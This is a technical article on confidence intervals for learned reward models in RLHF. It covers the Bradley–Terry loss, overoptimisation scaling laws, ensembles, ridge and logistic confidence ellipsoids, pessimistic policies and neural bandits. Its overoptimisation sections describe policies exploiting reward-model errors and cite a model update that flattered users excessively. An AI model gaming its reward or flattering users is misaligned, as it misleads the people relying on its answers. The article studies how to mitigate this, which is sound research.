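# Last-Layer Confidence Bounds for Learned Reward Models

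## Reward models, their last layer and how optimisation exploits their errors

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers, giving higher scores to answers that people are more likely to prefer. Developers train it on human comparisons of answers, then use its scores to train the language model. Each score is a single number that does not show how reliable it is. A last-layer confidence bound adds an interval around the score, computed from the features in the reward model's final layer. The interval is wider for answers that are less like the training data. It matters because training against a reward model tends to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

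### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reward models are used mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the procedure into three steps. First, in supervised fine-tuning, developers take a language model that can only continue text and train it on good example answers until it reliably responds to questions. Next, in reward modelling, people mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to reproduce their choices. Finally, in policy optimisation, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

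With no restraint, that last step can carry the policy a long way from the sensible model it started as. Developers therefore charge it for the distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, r the reward, π the policy and π₀ the fine-tuned model from the first step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they assign to answers, and β sets the weight of this penalty. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations use the penalty as of 2026. RLHF is now one stage of a longer training sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Learned rewards matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness.

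A reward model can also guide a policy's output without any further training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimisation for the reward model's score.

### What the comparisons determine

Almost every reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a reward and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of two points 88%, and no lead 50%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choices people made. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ the loss is

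$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

which is close to zero when the preferred answer is far ahead and grows when the rejected one leads.

Developers usually build the network by adding a linear layer with a single output to the fine-tuned language model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, write the result as two parts. The body turns a prompt x and answer y into an embedding e(x,y), a vector of d numbers, with d typically in the thousands. The head is a vector φ of d weights, and the reward is the dot product r(x,y) = φ·e(x,y). Nearly all of the model's parameters, often billions, produce e. Last-layer methods examine the much smaller head.

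The loss has a blind spot. Add to every reward a constant C(x), which may differ from prompt to prompt, and write r′ for the new reward:

$$r'(x,y^+) - r'(x,y^-) = [\,r(x,y^+) + C(x)\,] - [\,r(x,y^-) + C(x)\,]$$

$$= r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so adding the same constant to both does not change it. The comparisons therefore give information about differences between rewards but not about their absolute level. The data constrain the head φ only through φ·Δ, where the difference vector Δ = e(x,y⁺) − e(x,y⁻) is the embedding of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, so anything the two embeddings have in common cancels.

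A reward of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single score is not a probability that the answer is correct, and that anyone who needs one must add a separate calibration step. The problem also affects combinations of reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note that the lowest or the median of five scores is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). They therefore added a small penalty that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero, which sets the level by convention because the data cannot determine it. An interval around a single reward has the same problem, since the reward includes a C(x) that the comparisons don't measure, so an interval around the difference between two rewards is better justified.

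Even a reward that fits the comparisons perfectly may be the wrong one. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who sometimes don't attend to the question and fall back on a default preference, such as for familiar formats or concise answers. If that default is consistent, Bradley–Terry scores can represent it exactly, and the fitted reward then includes it. More comparisons from the same raters would only reinforce the error.

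### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality that score is meant to measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

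The proxy score climbed throughout, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold reward followed the curve d̃(α − κd̃), where d̃ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and κ are fitted constants, so the peak is at d̃ = α/(2κ). Under reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d̃(α − κ log d̃). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the decline, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. In their set-up, the KL penalty acted much like early stopping, because it limited how far the policy moved without improving the gold reward at a given distance.

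They attribute the fall to a shift away from the training data. Suppose the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons. The proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation produces longer and longer answers, until they are longer than any the proxy was trained on and extra length no longer makes them better. A developer can detect ordinary overfitting by testing on held-out data of the same kind, but that test can miss this problem because the held-out data come from the training distribution, which the policy has left.

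Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since tied the effect to the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the attainable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation does not increase the attainable gain. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. A plain log M did nearly as well in several tests, so the square root is less certain than the general finding that reward rises slowly with extra data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

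Overoptimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. The problem occurs outside simulations too. Lambert cites the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model flattered users to the point of applauding one who felt like a god and a prophet.

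A developer who watches only the score will get no warning of this, because the score looks the same whether it is based on thousands of similar comparisons or on extrapolation. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is little help. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, identical except for their random seeds. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 models with 3 billion parameters were all about 71% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models pretrained from different seeds chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. The training comparisons had not determined how many of the answers should be scored, and the models extrapolated differently.

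### Two kinds of uncertainty and two kinds of interval

Such gaps reflect epistemic uncertainty, which the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) defines as a lack of knowledge that more data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data. Preference data contain a lot of this noise, since human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

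The Bradley–Terry probability estimates how divided people are between two answers (aleatoric uncertainty), but it doesn't measure how uncertain that estimate is for lack of data (epistemic uncertainty). Suppose a reward model gives two answers equal scores and so predicts a 50% chance for each. Hundreds of people may have compared such answers and split evenly, or nobody may have compared anything like them and the scores are equal by accident. More labels would probably change the prediction only in the second case. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, observes that standard reward models ignore epistemic uncertainty.

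Epistemic uncertainty about a reward can be expressed as an interval, either a confidence interval or a Bayesian credible interval. A method for building 95% confidence intervals guarantees that if one collected the comparisons afresh many times and rebuilt the interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the fixed true reward. A 95% credible interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible head weights before any data arrive. One updates the prior on the comparisons actually collected and reports a range that holds 95% of the resulting probability, which describes belief about the reward. For a linear head the two approaches give nearly the same formula, but calculating a credible interval does not provide this guarantee about repeated data collection.

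### Ensembles and what they cost

The usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty comes from an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately. Coste and colleagues train five on identical data with different random seeds, which changes the starting weights of the head and the order of the examples. Where the data settle the matter the five should agree, and where they do not the scores should scatter. Policy training then uses a cautious reward, the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

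$$r_{\text{ens}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y) \;-\; \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}_i\,[\,r_i(x,y)\,]$$

where k is the number of models and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive this rule as the right form of caution when uncertainty about the reward follows a Gaussian distribution. Their derivation also supplies a default for γ, namely 1/(2β), where β is the price in the KL penalty.

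The variance across the ensemble is a rough measure of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members its relative error is about 71%. It also responds to label noise. When Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, the members' disagreement started out much higher. Some of that increase is legitimate, because noisy labels determine the reward less precisely, but the variance alone does not show how much. A worse problem is that all the members can make the same mistake, and then their agreement is not evidence that they are right. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that this happens especially far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

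Ensembles also need a lot of memory and computation. Five reward models of 7 billion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter, fill 70 gigabytes of memory before the policy is loaded, and each new answer has to pass through all five. Zhang and colleagues consider this impractical for large models, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls the computation prohibitive when reward models run during training. These objections are fair for full copies but less so for smaller designs. Each member can be a small set of trained add-on weights instead of a whole network, though every answer must still go through each set. The members can also share the body of the network and have separate heads, an approach that *UMM-RM* (2025) lists among the less demanding options. *POETS* (2026), which applies a shared trunk to an ensemble of policies, reports only 7.7% extra computation.

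This saving limits the ensemble's diversity, because members that share a body also share its features. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even sharing a pretraining seed made reward models' errors too similar. Their most diverse ensembles needed five separate pretraining runs.

### Reading doubt from the embedding

The last-layer approach uses a single reward model and estimates how well its training data determined the head. Zhang and colleagues focus on the head because it learns from the preference data alone, which makes it more likely than the features to fail when answers no longer resemble those data. The features in e(x,y) come largely from pretraining on vast amounts of text and tend to be useful well beyond the task at hand.

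Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space of d dimensions. The training comparisons test the head's weights repeatedly in directions where many of these arrows point, but leave them close to guesses where few do. A new answer's score is therefore doubtful if its embedding points in a direction that was rare in training. In the earlier example of long answers, if no training answer ran past 300 words, the training embeddings hardly extended in whatever direction registers extreme length, so the head's weight there is poorly known. If a policy writes 3,000 words, the embedding reaches far along that direction, and the score depends on a large number multiplied by a bad estimate of the weight.

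Calculating the interval requires a single d × d matrix that summarises the training embeddings and is computed once. Each answer then requires its usual pass through the reward model and a calculation of order d², which is small compared with the pass. The method depends on the embedding to reflect what is unusual about an answer. If the network maps a strange answer to an embedding similar to those in the training data, the interval will be narrow even though the score may be wrong.

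## The confidence bound when the features are fixed

The interval is proven valid if the embedding e(x,y) is fixed before training and the true reward is exactly φ\*·e(x,y) for some unknown head φ\*. The formula comes from this case, but developers usually train the reward model's body along with its head, which changes the embedding, so the proof no longer applies directly. The derivation is easiest if people give each answer a noisy numerical score. Comparisons need one more step, which introduces a constant that can make the proven interval extremely wide.

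### Ridge regression and the ellipsoid

Suppose the n training answers have embeddings e₁, …, eₙ, and answer i gets the score sᵢ = φ\*·eᵢ + ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is noise with mean zero. Ridge regression chooses the head that minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ|φ|², which keeps the weights small. The solution is

$$\hat\phi = M^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i s_i, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i e_i^\top .$$

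M measures how much data there is in each direction. For a unit vector u, the number uᵀMu is λ plus the sum of (u·eᵢ)² over the training answers, so it is large if many embeddings extend along u and only λ if none do.

Substituting the scores into the solution shows where the error comes from:

$$\hat\phi - \phi^* = M^{-1}(S - \lambda\phi^*), \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\eta_i e_i .$$

S is the accumulated noise, and λφ\* is the bias from a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. The natural measure of this error is the weighted length ‖v‖_M = √(vᵀMv), which counts a mistake more heavily in directions with more data. If φ\* has length at most B, the bias contributes at most √λ·B to this length.

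The noise term needs a theorem, which Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, published in 2011. They assume that the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale R, meaning that E[exp(tη)] ≤ exp(t²R²/2) for every t, so that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Any mean-zero noise that stays within an interval of length 2R qualifies. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

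$$\|\hat\phi - \phi^*\|_M \;\le\; b \;=\; R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\sqrt{\det M/\det(\lambda I)}}{\delta}} \;+\; \sqrt{\lambda}\,B .$$

The heads φ within this distance of φ̂ form an ellipsoid. Along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue m, it extends b/√m from the centre, so it is longest in the directions with the least data.

The proof is short. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, begin with a fixed vector u and the quantity exp(u·S/R − ½Σ(u·eᵢ)²). Its expectation is at most 1, because the sub-Gaussian assumption limits each factor in turn. Choosing the best u after seeing S would give the desired bound at once, but the expectation is only under control for a u chosen beforehand. They therefore average over all u with Gaussian weights, a technique known as the method of mixtures. The average works out exactly:

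$$\sqrt{\frac{\det(\lambda I)}{\det M}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{S^\top M^{-1}S}{2R^2}\right),$$

and its expectation is still at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, and taking logarithms gives the noise part of b.

The argument does not require the embeddings to be independent of earlier noise, so the theorem covers data chosen on the basis of previous results. It also holds for all n at once, so a developer can check the interval after every batch of labels and the guarantee still holds. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that several earlier papers contained errors because they overlooked the dependence of embeddings on earlier noise. Reward models have the same dependence when a developer uses the current model to choose which answers people label next.

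Besides keeping M invertible, the term λI can affect whether a useful bound exists. If λ is zero, doubling the length of every embedding leaves SᵀM⁻¹S unchanged, which raises the question of whether a bound can also be independent of the embeddings' scale. *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a bound exists in one dimension, where it grows like log n. In two or more dimensions, the paper proves that no useful bound of this kind holds in general when earlier noise can influence later embeddings. One solution is to assume that each new embedding comes from a sufficiently spread-out distribution. The more common solution is to keep λ and accept a bound that depends on it and on an assumed limit B. This difficulty does not arise for a fixed dataset whose embeddings do not depend on the labels.

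### From the ellipsoid to an interval

An ellipsoid for φ becomes an interval for the reward through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a dot product by the product of the two lengths. For any embedding e,

$$|\hat\phi\cdot e - \phi^*\cdot e| = \big|\,M^{1/2}(\hat\phi-\phi^*)\cdot M^{-1/2}e\,\big| \;\le\; \|\hat\phi-\phi^*\|_M\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e} \;\le\; b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e}.$$

The last expression is the width. Given the ellipsoid, it cannot be smaller, because some head on the ellipsoid's surface gives exactly the reward φ̂·e − b√(eᵀM⁻¹e). The lower end of the interval is therefore the lowest reward that any head in the ellipsoid gives.

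If a model has two features, λ = 1, and 102 training answers, 99 with embedding (1,0) and three with embedding (0,1), then M = diag(100, 4) and M⁻¹ = diag(0.01, 0.25).

| Embedding e | eᵀM⁻¹e | Width |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.01 | 0.10b |
| (0,1) | 0.25 | 0.50b |
| (1,1) | 0.26 | 0.51b |
| (3,0) | 0.09 | 0.30b |

The answer (1,1) is almost exactly as uncertain as (0,1), because the two features' squared contributions add and the poorly known feature's is much larger. The last row shows that width also grows with the length of the embedding, even in a direction with plenty of data. One more label for (0,1) would cut its width from 0.50b to 0.45b, whereas one more for (1,0) would hardly change any of the widths.

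With R = 1, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives b = √(2 log(20/0.05)) + 1 ≈ 4.5, so the intervals are about ±0.45 for (1,0) and ±2.2 for (0,1). If φ̂ = (0.3, 0.6), then (0,1) has the higher score, but the lower ends of the intervals are about −0.15 for (1,0) and −1.6 for (0,1), so (1,0) ranks higher by lower bound.

### Why a search for high scores does not break it

An ordinary 95% interval applies to one answer chosen in advance. If a developer computes an interval for each of 1,000 answers, on average 50 will miss the true reward, and in about half of those cases the score will be too high. A policy that selects for high scores will tend to pick those overrated answers, so the intervals fail much more often on the answers it picks than on answers in general.

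The ellipsoid avoids this because the bound can fail only if φ\* lies outside the ellipsoid. If φ\* is inside, the Cauchy–Schwarz step holds for every embedding simultaneously, including those of answers written after the data were collected, so a policy cannot find an exception however much it searches.

This protection makes the interval very wide in high dimensions. With λ = R = B = 1 and δ = 0.05 again, the formula gives b ≈ 116 for 4,096 features and 100,000 training answers whose embeddings have length 1 and spread evenly over all directions. The width for any embedding of length 1 is then about 23. The same assumptions already limit the true reward to between −1 and 1, so the interval rules out no possible values. Uneven embeddings give a smaller determinant and therefore a smaller b, but this calculation helps explain why practitioners tend to tune b instead of computing it. The choice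 of b does not affect which of two answers is more uncertain, because b scales both widths equally.

### What comparisons tell about the head

For comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss with the same kind of penalty is

$$\ell(\phi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma(\phi\cdot\Delta_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}|\phi|^2 .$$

Setting its gradient to zero gives what statisticians call the score equation:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-\sigma(\hat\phi\cdot\Delta_i)\big]\Delta_i = \lambda\hat\phi .$$

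The bracket is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person did not make, so a comparison affects the fit most when its outcome was unlikely under the model. At the true head φ\*, the sum on the left has mean zero. If the first answer wins with probability p, the pair contributes (1 − p) times the difference between the embeddings when it wins and −p times that difference when it loses, which average to zero. The sum is therefore pure noise, and it plays the role that S played in ridge regression.

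The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, shows how sharply the data determine φ:

$$\nabla^2\ell(\phi) = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma'(\phi\cdot\Delta_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top, \qquad \sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\,[1-\sigma(z)] .$$

This is the difference covariance H with Bradley–Terry weights. Unlike M, it uses differences between embeddings, in which shared features cancel, and it weights each comparison by σ′, the slope of the sigmoid. This weight is 0.25 for two equally good answers and close to zero when one is far ahead. An answer that leads by 4 points wins 98% of the time, so seeing it win once more reveals little about whether the lead is 4 points or 5. About 14 such comparisons carry as much information as one between equally good answers.

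Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give an example of a shared feature. Let two answers to a prompt have embeddings (1,1) and (1,0), so that Δ is always (0,1) or (0,−1). With λ = 1 and 99 comparisons, the unweighted H is diag(1, 100). The difference between the rewards has width 0.10b, while the reward of the answer (1,1) taken alone has width 1.005b, and no number of further comparisons will bring that below b. Zhu and colleagues suggest subtracting a fixed reference embedding v from every embedding before computing the width, and recommend the most common embedding in the data. This doesn't change which answer has the highest reward. In the example, taking v = (1,0) leaves only the direction that the comparisons measured. (Methods for reward models often use M in place of H, which hides the problem.)

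### The smallest slope

To turn the logistic Hessian into an ellipsoid, the usual proofs replace every weight σ′ by the smallest value it could take, κ. If embeddings have length at most L and heads have length at most B, each reward lies between −LB and LB, two rewards can differ by up to 2LB, and

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}} .$$

Zhu and colleagues call this constant γ. Their lemma has LB in the exponents where their proof has 2LB, and the proof has the correct value. The constant shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards grows:

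| Largest reward difference | Chance that the better answer wins | κ | 1/κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 57 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 405 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

Their argument then has three steps. Because the curvature is at least κ times ΣΔΔᵀ throughout the allowed region, the loss must rise at least quadratically as φ moves away from φ\*. The fitted head has a loss no higher than that of φ\*, so the noise in the gradient must make up for the whole rise, which limits the distance between the two heads to about 1/κ times the size of that noise. And the noise, measured in the norm that H⁻¹ defines, has a squared size of order d + log(1/δ), roughly one unit for each direction. Written for H as an unweighted sum, with λ rescaled to match, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ

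$$\|\hat\phi-\phi^*\|_H \;\le\; b \;=\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2}+\lambda B^2},$$

where C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The Cauchy–Schwarz step is the same as before and gives the width b√(eᵀH⁻¹e). The radius lacks the log n of the ridge bound because the theorem treats the compared answers as fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover comparisons that someone chose on the basis of earlier labels.

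Developers often ask people to rank several answers and then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, but in Zhu and colleagues' theorem for this case, n is still the number of rankings. Someone who adds all 36 matrices ΔΔᵀ to H must therefore make b six times as large to keep the guarantee.

Part of the factor 1/κ is real, because a dataset of one-sided comparisons leaves the size of the reward gaps uncertain. But the proof treats every comparison as if it were the most one-sided possible. Classical theory says that for large n the error φ̂ − φ\* is approximately normal with covariance H⁻¹, where H includes its Bradley–Terry weights. Suppose 1,000 comparisons of evenly matched answers measure the same direction, with differences of length 1. The weighted H is about 250 in that direction, so the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.06. If the assumptions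 allow reward differences of up to 6 anywhere, the proven width in that direction is at least 405/√1,000 ≈ 13, before multiplying by √d and C. Even in the worst case, the standard deviation from the weighted matrix is at most 1/√κ times √(eᵀH⁻¹e) with unweighted H, and here that factor is 20 instead of 405.

### Generalised linear bandits and the price of covering every direction

The constant κ was already standard in research on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's outcome. *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Lu and Zhou, 2017) studies the case with K actions in each round, such as news articles to show, and an outcome such as a click. Each action has a feature vector x, and its expected outcome is μ(φ\*·x) for a fixed increasing function μ. A comparison of two answers fits this form if x is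 the difference between their embeddings, μ is the sigmoid, and the outcome is 1 when the first answer wins.

They prove an ellipsoid for data that the learner chooses as it goes along. Its radius is

$$\frac{R}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\log\!\Big(1+\frac{2n}{d}\Big)+\log\frac{1}{\delta}} ,$$

provided that some initial random choices have put at least one unit of data in every direction. The bound has the same structure as the ridge bound, with the noise R divided by the smallest slope. Their κ is a little more forgiving than Zhu and colleagues', since it is the smallest slope over heads within distance 1 of φ\* and not over all allowed heads. Later work on neural bandits and reward models builds on this combination of a maximum-likelihood estimate, a matrix of features and a radius.

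Li and colleagues also prove a bound for one direction at a time. If the outcomes are independent given the features, then for any single x, with probability at least 1 − 3δ,

$$|x\cdot(\hat\phi-\phi^*)| \;\le\; \frac{3R}{\kappa}\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\,\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}, \qquad V=\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top .$$

This bound does not depend on the dimension d. In rescaled coordinates, the error φ̂ − φ\* has length about √d and a random direction, so its component along any x chosen beforehand is about 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound also covers an x that points exactly along the error, which makes it √d times larger, or 64 times for d = 4,096.

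Whether a developer needs this factor depends on how the answers are chosen. In best-of-n sampling from a policy that has never been trained on the reward model, the candidate answers do not depend on the noise in the reward model's labels. The developer can therefore divide the failure probability δ among the n answers, which replaces log(1/δ) with log(n/δ). The square root of log(n/δ) is only 3.7 even for n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05. Policy training moves the policy towards answers that the fitted head overrates, so the bound has to hold for every possible answer. Dividing δ among all sequences of, say, 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would add about 11,500 to the logarithm. That is already more than d, so the ellipsoid gives a tighter bound.

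The one-direction theorem also has a condition that no reward model could meet. The smallest eigenvalue of V must be at least 512μ₂²R²(d² + log(1/δ))/κ⁴, where μ₂ bounds the second derivative of μ. With Li and colleagues' value of 1/4 for the sigmoid, R = 1/2, the most favourable κ and d = 4,096, the eigenvalue must exceed 30 billion, which takes more than 100 trillion comparisons if the feature vectors have length at most 1. The theorem therefore can't be used to certify an interval, though it helps explain where √d comes from.

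### Recent work on the exponential factor

Until recently, known guarantees for RLHF that collects new comparisons during training needed a number of comparisons exponential in the range of rewards, R_max. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, give the first algorithm whose requirement is only polynomial. They trace the exponential to the relation

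$$\text{error in the reward} \;\approx\; \frac{\text{error in the preference probability}}{\sigma'(\text{reward gap})} .$$

Suppose two good answers are 6 and 7 points better than a weak reference answer. They beat the reference 99.75% and 99.91% of the time, and telling those rates apart takes thousands of comparisons. If people compare the two good answers directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough to show which is better.

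Chen and colleagues therefore change the opponent. Training proceeds in stages, and in each stage the policy's answers compete with those of a fixed sampler. At the end of the stage, the algorithm replaces the sampler with the improved policy. Opponents stay close in quality, so the sigmoid stays steep. They prove in a key lemma that when an answer leads its opponent by no more than 1 point, its shortfall in reward relative to the best answer is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win rate. This improvement comes from collecting better comparisons, so it does not narrow the interval around a reward model already trained on one-sided comparisons.

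Other recent theory still includes the factor. In *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, Jia (2026) trains a policy against the least favourable reward model in a confidence set and proves that the regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy, is of order d√K/κ after K rounds. (Jia defines κ inversely, as an upper limit on 1/σ′.) Jia's lower bound for any algorithm is d√K, with no κ, so this analysis does not settle whether the factor is necessary. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) drop the Bradley–Terry model and allow cyclic preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They also assume a positive minimum slope, which they describe as standard.

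### Acting on the lower bound

An interval is useful for training only if it leads to better choices. Zhu and colleagues prove that it can. They compare the policy that maximises the fitted reward with a pessimistic policy, which maximises the lower bound

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\phi\cdot(\bar e_\pi - v) - b\,\sqrt{(\bar e_\pi - v)^\top H^{-1}(\bar e_\pi - v)} ,$$

where ē_π is the average embedding of the policy's answers and v is the reference embedding.

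Write J(π) for the policy's true average reward, measured from the same reference, π\* for the best policy and π̂ for the pessimistic one. The loss splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) = [J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)] + [\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)] + [\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)] .$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximises Ĵ. The last bracket is at most zero whenever φ\* lies in the ellipsoid, because Ĵ is then a lower bound on J. That leaves J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*), which is at most twice the width at π\*. The pessimistic policy therefore does well if the comparisons cover the best policy's answers, even if they cover all other answers badly. The same argument works with any policy in place of π\*, so π̂ is nearly as good as every policy that the data cover well. For the policy that maximises the plain estimate, the last bracket can be large and positive, because that policy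 may choose the answers whose scores are too high.

Zhu and colleagues construct a case where this happens. There are four possible answers, and the true head is (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between answers 1 and 2, and the other is between answers 2 and 3. The widths below omit λ.

| Answer | Embedding | True reward | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1,0) | −0.9 | slightly more than b |
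| 2 | (1,0,0) | −1.0 | b |
| 3 | (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0,1,0) | 0.1 | b/√(n−1) |

Answer 3 is one point better than answer 2, but answer 2 wins their only comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and the plain policy chooses answer 1 or 2, losing at least one point compared with answer 4. More data do not help because all the additional comparisons are between answers 1 and 2, which share the first feature, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n.

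The pessimistic policy subtracts about b from the estimated rewards of answers 1 and 2. Heads in this example have length at most 2, so a b slightly above 2 is enough to rank answer 1 below answer 4. If b is much larger, the policy may choose answer 3 for a long time. With b = 20, the lower bound for answer 4 becomes positive only after roughly 40,000 comparisons, but choosing answer 3 loses only 0.1 in reward.

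In simulations of this example with n between 10 and 500 comparisons, each repeated 100 times, the estimation error shrank as n grew, but the plain policy kept losing reward. This error weights each direction by its share of the data, and the first feature's share is only 1/n, so a large mistake in that direction adds little to the total. Accuracy on held-out comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the mistake either, for the same reason.

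The example is deliberately lopsided, so it proves that the plain estimate can fail but doesn't show how often it does. Pessimism can fail too, because the policy will avoid the best answers if they lie in a poorly covered direction. No method can avoid this problem entirely, since Zhu and colleagues prove that on the hardest problems with a given level of coverage, every method loses at least a constant times √(d/n), multiplied by the width factor at the best policy.

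Their theorem also differs from most RLHF practice in having no KL penalty and in subtracting one width for the policy's average embedding, rather than a separate width from each answer's score. The average of the individual widths is never smaller than the width for the average embedding, so scoring answers individually is at least as cautious as the theorem requires. More importantly, the theorem assumes fixed features. Zhu and colleagues' extension to rewards that are non-linear in the trained weights has an additional error term that does not shrink as the number of comparisons grows.

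## Neural bandits: extending the bound to learned features

Bandit research offers two ways to extend the proofs for fixed features to networks whose embeddings change during training. NeuralUCB treats all the network's weights as one very large linear model. Neural-LinUCB computes the interval from the last layer only and adds an error term for what the embedding fails to capture. The last-layer bound for reward models takes its form from Neural-LinUCB.

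### Contextual bandits and the highest upper bound

In a contextual bandit, such as the earlier problem of choosing news articles, a learner picks one of K actions in each of T rounds. It sees a feature vector x for every action, but observes a noisy reward only for the one it picks. The learner's regret is its total loss compared with choosing the best action x\* every time:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,r(x_t^*) - r(x_t)\,\big]$$

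A learner that chooses at random loses about the same amount in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. If regret grows only in proportion to √T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

LinUCB, a standard method for linear rewards, computes the ridge-regression interval for every action and chooses the action with the highest upper end, φ̂·x + b√(xᵀM⁻¹x). In the earlier example with M = diag(100, 4), the upper ends are about 0.75 for (1,0) and 2.8 for (0,1), so LinUCB chooses (0,1), even though its lower bound is smaller. Optimism makes sense here because the learner sees the result of its choice. If (0,1) turns out badly, the new data lower its score and narrow its interval.

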